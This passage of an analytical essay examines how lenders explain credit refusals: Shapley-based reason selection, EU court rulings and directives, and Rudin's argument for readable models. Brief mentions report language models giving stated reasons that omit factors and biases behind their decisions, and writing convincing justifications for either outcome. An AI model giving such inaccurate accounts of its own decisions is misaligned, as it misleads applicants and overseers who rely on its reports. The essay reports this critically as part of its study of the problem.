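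Grouping features also reduces the computation. Nair and colleagues consider the exact calculation practical for up to about 20 features, so a model with 652 would have to use groups. With the 14 groups from the FinRegLab study, the calculation would require 16,384 scores.

The lender still has to describe a group of features to the applicant, and the group's Shapley value doesn't show which of those features to print on the notice. The same is true of Sudjianto and Burakov's block for revolving credit.

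### Does the procedure pick the right reasons?

Shanklin and colleagues examined whether the form, rules and purposes of credit notices justify this procedure's choice of approved profile and its way of ranking factors that act jointly.

On the first, they conclude that the profile should be close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, one of the CFPB's two examples uses applicants who narrowly qualified, and applicants need to know where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a profile, and they discuss using the nearest point on the approval line, but their demonstration uses a much stronger profile. Their first applicant missed the 25 percent limit by 0.22 in log-odds, yet the explanation divides up the 3.24 gap between the applicant and that profile. Most of the explanation therefore describes the difference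 between a borderline applicant and an excellent one.

The second choice is harder to settle. To examine it, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote the procedure as a test of notices of equal length:

score of notice N = corr over sets D of [ s(x) − s(x without D), share of N that is in D ]

To test a notice, a program resets a random set of the applicant's factors to the approved profile's values, using the same weights as Kernel SHAP. A notice does well if the applicant's risk score falls further when the program resets more of the factors listed in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this test ranks notices in the same order as the average Shapley value of their listed factors.

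For the refused applicant under the interacting model, with the problem-free reference profile and room for two reasons, the test gives these results:

| Problems named | Shapley weights | Resetting one problem at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 0.69 | −0.96 |
| History and utilisation | 0.43 | 0.96 |

The notice the procedure would choose is the best of the six possible pairs in the first column and the worst in the second.

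One argument for the Shapley version is that splitting the 4 shared points between history and utilisation avoids counting them twice. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that this justifies the ranking only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the gap, and that definition isn't in the official comments.

Naming history and utilisation would better serve the purpose of the notice, because they are the two problems most worth correcting. If the utilisation figure in the file was wrong, a notice that named only the delinquency and the inquiries would give the applicant no reason to check that figure.

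Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a model adds a penalty if *either* of two problems is present. If an applicant has both, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule, but conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking should explain why sharing out joint effects matters more than pointing applicants to the most consequential problems.

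In the worked example, the two choices are connected. Two files that score −0.5, just inside the interacting model's approval line, each differ from the applicant's in only one respect. The first has normal utilisation, and the second has a longer history. Utilisation accounts for the whole 4-point gap between the applicant and the first file, and history accounts for the whole gap with the second. Delinquency and inquiries contribute nothing to either gap because the approved files have them too. Moving the profile close to the line, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, would therefore reverse the original notice. But there would still be no mathematical reason to prefer either file, and the choice between them would decide which reason the applicant reads.

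### What applicants can ask for in Europe

European law gives applicants different rights, most of which apply only to automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. That person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and can usually have a human review the decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether that information must include an explanation of the individual decision, but two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made the requirement much clearer.

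The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The bureau told the applicant their score and outlined its scoring method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the bureau would owe no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

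The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

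The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This comes close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

The new Consumer Credit Directive is more specific to lending. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review. EU countries had to apply their national versions of the directive from November 20, 2026, so these rights are only weeks old. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, the directive also covers cases in which a person makes the final decision with a model's help.

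Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, but a loan applicant can rely on Article 86 only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not postpone Article 86 itself, but under such a delay a lender could argue that its model does not yet count as high-risk. In December 2026, an applicant can therefore rely more safely on the GDPR and the national laws under the credit directive.

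India's approach is closer to the American one, because the duty to give reasons applies whether or not the decision was automated. In 2007 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, told banks to give the main reasons in writing when they reject a loan application, whatever the amount.

### Do complex models face a lower standard?

None of these rules sets a lower standard for complex models. In the United States, lenders must describe the factors actually scored, even when the model is hard to explain. In Europe, guidelines that data protection authorities adopted in 2018 state that complexity is no excuse for failing to inform people.

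American law requires little detail about any model. A notice can name the right factors without giving their amounts, direction or interactions, so a lender can produce a notice in the correct form even with a very complex model. Knowing that those factors were the principal reasons is harder. With a scorecard, the lender can check this by arithmetic after choosing a comparison group. With a model whose factors interact, the lender also has to decide how to rank their joint effects, which the official comments don't mention. The CFPB's clearest statement that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations was in the circular it withdrew.

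A lender that uses a large language model can't rely on copying the model's stated reasons into a refusal notice. Arcuschin and colleagues found that these reasons can leave out factors that affected the decision.

Simple models don't automatically meet the standard either. Many scorecards sort features into bands, so two almost identical applicants on either side of a boundary can get different decisions. Nair and colleagues argue that a lender can't reasonably justify this difference to the applicant who was refused. They raise the same objection to tree ensembles, but note that the jumps in score may be smaller because many trees contribute to it.

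## Do explanations after the fact make lenders accountable, or should the model be readable?

Giving reasons makes a lender accountable only if someone can act on them. The information that person needs depends on their purpose. An applicant might want to correct an error in the file, qualify next time or contest the decision, while a regulator might want to know whether the lender discriminates.

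| Purpose | Most useful information |
|---|---|
| Correct an error | The factors that counted, with the values in the file |
| Qualify next time | Changes the applicant can make that would lead to approval |
| Contest the decision | The standard the lender applied, and whether it applies the same one to others |
| Expose discrimination | Decisions on many applicants, or on pairs of files that differ in one respect |

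A list of the factors behind a denial can help an applicant spot a delinquency that belongs to someone else. American notices don't have to give the factors' values, though, so the applicant may also need the credit report. Counterfactual explanations suit someone who wants to qualify next time, if the lender allows for side effects of the changes they suggest. No single explanation is good evidence about discrimination, because a lender could give women the same reasons as men and still refuse women more often. Arcuschin and colleagues had to compare approval rates across many applications to find biases that language models didn't mention.

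People in the credit business disagree about how well American notices serve these purposes. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), an officer at one lender argued that having to give reasons makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable publicly disclosing what their model relies on. Other analysts replied that applicants can rarely act on the notices.

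Studies with real people give little support to either side. Górski reports that lawyers were unsure what to make of explanations from LIME, SHAP and a similar method for neural networks. They were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, but the explanations were passages of text with some fragments highlighted. Highlighted text is very different from four reasons on a notice, so this is mainly evidence against an unfamiliar format. Readable models can confuse people too. In the test by Slack and colleagues, nearly a quarter of answers about a very small decision tree were wrong. None of the participants in these studies was trying to understand why they had been refused themselves.

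### The lender chooses the explanation

A bank that has refused someone a loan may prefer an explanation that the applicant can't use against it, whereas an engineer debugging a model wants the most revealing one available. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this conflict of interest makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for holding lenders to account. A refused applicant may get only one letter, and so may be unable to test the lender's explanations over the years, as people do with an expert they come to trust.

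The lender can choose among many defensible explanations without lying. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset. They also used four methods to explain one boosted-tree model's result for one person and got markedly different lists of important features. The choice of model can also change the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they agreed on a patient.

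The comparison file can also change the main reason, as the worked example showed. With the interacting model, the lender could put any of the four problems first, without a mistake in the arithmetic, by choosing among four files that it would approve. The points are Shapley values:

| Comparison file | Main reason for the refusal |
|---|---|
| None of the four problems | Delinquency (3 points) |
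| Delinquency only | Many inquiries (2.5) |
| High utilisation only | Short history (4) |
| Short history only | High utilisation (4) |

The lender also has latitude in how it words an explanation. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a consumer whose credit report says of card use "the lower the better", but also says that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. Both statements may accurately reflect how the score works, but the consumer can't tell whether to use more credit or less. Researchers have also shown that a model's owner can deliberately make its explanations look innocuous.

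### Would fixed rules or audits solve the problem?

A regulator could require lenders to fix the method, the comparison group and the wording before any applications arrive. That would stop a lender from picking a convenient reason for each applicant. The reasons still wouldn't be uniquely correct because, according to Bordt and colleagues, there is no clear criterion for choosing the comparison group. The lender could also still influence the reasons through its choice of model, but designing a whole model to produce convenient reasons for thousands of future applicants is surely harder than choosing a comparison group for one.

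Outside audit addresses a different weakness, which is that developers may assess their own explanations. *Five policy uses* draws on a view of accountability in which someone provides information, a separate forum judges it, and consequences follow. Developers who assess their own explanations fill all of these roles. In 2011 guidance, US bank regulators asked for "effective challenge" of models by independent teams with enough influence to force changes. But the guidance was not binding, and it covered how banks should manage their own models.

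Bordt and colleagues think an auditor with access to the model should ignore the lender's explanations. An auditor who can submit test applications can compare approval rates between groups directly. One who can also see the source code and training data can check whether the explanation software ran properly, but still has no correct explanation to compare the output with.

This is convincing for discrimination but less so for errors in individual files. An auditor who runs thousands of test applications won't notice that one applicant's delinquency belongs to a stranger with the same name, but the applicant might if the notice mentions it. Auditors could also help individuals more directly by rerunning a sample of real refusals with the stated problems corrected to see whether the decisions change. They would need records like those Earnest agreed to keep.

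### Is a justification better than an explanation?

Górski argues that applicants need a justification of the decision more than a technical account of how the model reached it. The argument relies on a philosophical distinction between how people arrive at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and the reasoning that connects them, but isn't expected to describe the nerve signals and hunches behind the ruling. A judge who consults an expert can't simply report that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't justify a decision by saying that its scoring system made it.

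Under this proposal, the model's inner workings can stay hidden. The bank would explain what kinds of data it used, why they were relevant and how the score fitted into the decision, with reference to the law and the contract. Górski suggests that language models could draft these justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because the models sometimes invent facts.

Górski is right that a faithful explanation may not justify anything. If a model adds 4 points for an applicant's religion, reporting this accurately doesn't make it acceptable.

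But a respectable justification may have little to do with the decision. Suppose the lender that uses the interacting model writes that it refused the applicant because a past delinquency and many inquiries are recognised signs of risk. The facts are correct and the reasoning is sound. Yet the same lender would approve someone who had only those two problems, because their score would be −0.5. The letter doesn't explain why the lender treated the two applicants differently, and neither could discover the difference in treatment without access to the model or the other's file.

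A justification therefore has to be faithful at least in that the lender applies the same reasons to other cases. Lawyers can check court rulings for consistency because many are published, but loan applicants can't compare their letters with those sent to others. Language models could make this problem worse because they can write good reasons for either outcome, as Claude Sonnet 4 did for two applicants with the same debt-to-income ratio. Górski makes a good case for rewriting explanations in terms applicants can use, but someone still has to check what the model did.

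### Rudin's case for readable models

A lender could avoid much of this by using a model that needs no separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues for using such models whenever the stakes are high.

Rudin's central argument is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that reproduced everything the model does would be the model. If an explanation matches the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. This argument works well against surrogates that imitate an entire model, but less well against narrower claims. For example, "With normal utilisation, we would have approved you" can be exactly true without reproducing anything else about the model.

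Even an accurate imitation of a model can rely on features the model doesn't use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a secret system that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the imitation could use race even if COMPAS doesn't.

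Models with many inputs also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If each input had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of forms would contain at least one error, compared with about 5 percent for a model with five inputs.

A model with three short rules was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. It used only age, sex and the number of past offences, and one rule predicted that men aged 18 to 20 would be arrested again. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, and a regulator who could read a credit model with a rule like that would spot the problem immediately.

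Rudin suspects that accurate readable models are common because many datasets have a large Rashomon set, meaning that many very different models fit the data almost equally well. At least one of those models is probably simple. This is a conjecture, and finding the simple model can take expert knowledge and a lot of computation. A company may also have little reason to look for one, since it can't easily charge for a simple formula.

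Rudin therefore suggests two rules. One would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder one would make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, so that others could judge whether the gain in accuracy justified using an opaque model.

### The readable entry in the FICO challenge

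Rudin's main example from lending is a 2018 FICO competition that supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines, with 23 features. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Her team built a readable model instead. One reason, according to the team's original paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), was that all 23 features already had a clear meaning.

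The model sorts the features into ten groups, such as delinquency and the age of accounts. A small scorecard turns each group into a risk between 0 and 1, and a final step combines the groups:

rₖ = σ(bₖ + Σ fₚ(xₚ))

risk = σ(b + Σ αₖrₖ)

Here fₚ gives the points for feature *p*, rₖ is the risk from group *k*, αₖ is that group's weight, bₖ and b are constants, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The model is also *monotonic* in each feature for which the data providers specified a direction, so a worse value on one of these features can never lower the estimated risk.

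A person can follow every step, but the model isn't fully additive. Each group's points pass through σ before the final sum, so features in the same group interact. For example, a late payment raises its group's risk by less when that risk is already close to 1.

Its automatic reasons also need editing because they can be redundant. For one demonstration case with a 95.2 percent risk, the four listed factors included both that the average account in the file was at most 48 months old and that it was at most 69 months old.

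Chen and colleagues compared the model with others, both on the original features and after sorting each feature into the bands that the readable model uses:

| Model | AUC, original features | AUC, banded features |
|---|---|---|
| Readable two-layer model | – | 0.806 |
| Fully additive version | – | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.800 |

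The differences in the last column are much smaller than the variation between test samples. XGBoost did better than logistic regression on the original features, but banding removed its lead. The likely reason, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, is that a tree's output changes in steps, which suits features with thresholds, such as debt ratios, and banding makes a simpler model's output change in steps too.

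The readable model received FICO's Recognition Award. The competition also tested explanations on a data scientist, rather than on applicants. FICO announced that the winning team had scored highest on how useful its explanations were to the data scientist, who couldn't see the model's prediction, and on how quickly the data scientist could go through them.

### How much accuracy does readability cost?

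One dataset with 23 features isn't enough to settle this question. In the FinRegLab study, XGBoost was clearly more accurate than logistic regression, though it also had far more features.

The number of features doesn't explain every gap in performance. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports an AUC of about 0.775 for XGBoost and 0.719 for logistic regression on records of Taiwanese credit card customers. On survey data from four East African countries, the gap was only about 0.02, but those models predicted who had a bank account, not who would default.

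These comparisons use logistic regression, which isn't the most flexible readable model. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, tested two newer readable models on LendingClub loans. An *explainable boosting machine* learns a separate curve for each feature from many small trees and can add joint effects for pairs of features. *Penalised logistic tree regression* is a logistic regression with extra yes-or-no inputs taken from trees with one or two splits. With ten features, these models performed about as well as an XGBoost model with about 87.

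The researchers used SHAP on the XGBoost model to choose the ten features. In Bordt and colleagues' terms, this is a cooperative use of explanation. A misleading SHAP value might lead the researchers to choose a worse feature, but they would see the effect when they tested the readable model, and no applicant would receive the SHAP value as a reason.

Lenders can also keep gradient boosting but constrain it to be monotonic, so that its predictions move in only one direction as a feature such as debt or income rises. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much this reduces AUC across five public credit datasets and three boosting programs. The loss ranged from almost nothing to 2.9 percent. It was typically below 0.2 percent on large datasets and highest on small ones where the constraints covered many features.

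But monotonicity doesn't make a model readable. The interacting model is monotonic, since none of the four problems lowers the score, but the lender still has to decide how to divide the joint effect of history and utilisation between the two. A constrained ensemble may also have hundreds of trees.

So readable models can often come close to the accuracy of opaque ones on public credit data with a few dozen features, if they are built carefully. The FinRegLab study didn't include an additive model, so it is less clear whether one could match XGBoost on a credit bureau's 652 features. Even a small loss of accuracy would matter to a borrower whom a readable model refused and a more accurate one would have approved, however clear the explanation.

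### A readable model with an opaque correction

Kanziga and colleagues look for a compromise. Their hybrid model starts with a logistic scorecard and then trains boosted trees to correct its errors. On the Taiwanese data, it was about as accurate as XGBoost. For each person, they calculate how much of the prediction comes from the scorecard:

ρ = scorecard probability / (scorecard probability + size of the correction)

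They call a prediction fully interpretable if ρ is at least 0.9 and mainly driven by machine learning if ρ is below 0.7. Only about 6 percent of people in each dataset had fully interpretable predictions.

In the East African data, rural respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than urban ones to be in the opaque group. People with primary education or less were 32 points more likely to be in it than those with more schooling. Men and women were almost equally likely to be in it. If a lender used such a model, some groups could get worse explanations than others even when the model's overall fairness scores looked good.

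The formula may have produced part of that gap. With a correction of 0.05, ρ is 0.95 if the scorecard gives a probability of 0.9, but only 0.67 if it gives 0.1. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that a high probability makes a person more likely to be placed in the interpretable group. If rural and less educated people are less likely to have bank accounts, as seems plausible, the formula would tend to put them in the opaque group even if their corrections were no larger.

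### How a readable model can still fail an applicant

Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. An explainable boosting machine with ten features has ten curves and can include up to 45 pairs of features. With 87 features, it could include up to 3,741 pairs. An analyst can look up any one curve or pair, but an applicant would struggle to see how they add up to a refusal.

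A feature itself can also be opaque. One input to the FICO model is an "external risk estimate", which condenses other signs of risk into a single number. A value of 33 contributes about 1.8 points to its group. The applicant can follow that calculation without knowing why the estimate is so low. The tree-based logistic regression has inputs that equal 1 only when one feature is below its threshold and another is above its own threshold, which are hard to describe in a short phrase on a notice.

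Lenders may also keep a readable model secret because a competitor could copy it. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) worry that lenders will stay with opaque models unless they can protect readable ones. Giving reasons that accurately reflect the model's decisions makes copying easier, because each reason reveals how the model treats a whole group of people. The researchers therefore designed a method that gives such reasons while disclosing as little about the model as possible.

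The method works on models made of if-then rules. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. It might tell an applicant aged 20 or under that the reason was "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". Zhong and colleagues count this explanation as faithful because it contains the whole real rule and the lender would refuse everyone it describes. They point out that the lender could have split its rule into two, one for each age group, without changing any decision. If several rules apply, the lender needs to give only one, with a note that there may be others.

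This method adds conditions so that the reason covers as few people as possible, whereas Anchors, the rule-based method described earlier, looks for the rule that covers the most. The applicant could easily conclude that turning 21 would help, although age made no difference to the decision. An American lender might not be able to use such a reason, since a notice must describe the factors actually considered or scored.

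Rudin argued for readable models partly on the ground that they provide their own explanations. But if the lender keeps a readable model secret, the applicant still receives a statement that the lender has selected and can't check it against the model. Bordt and colleagues expected that most of their criticism of after-the-fact explanations wouldn't apply to readable models, but left the question to future research. The criticism still applies to a secret readable model unless an independent auditor can read the model and compare it with the reasons applicants receive.
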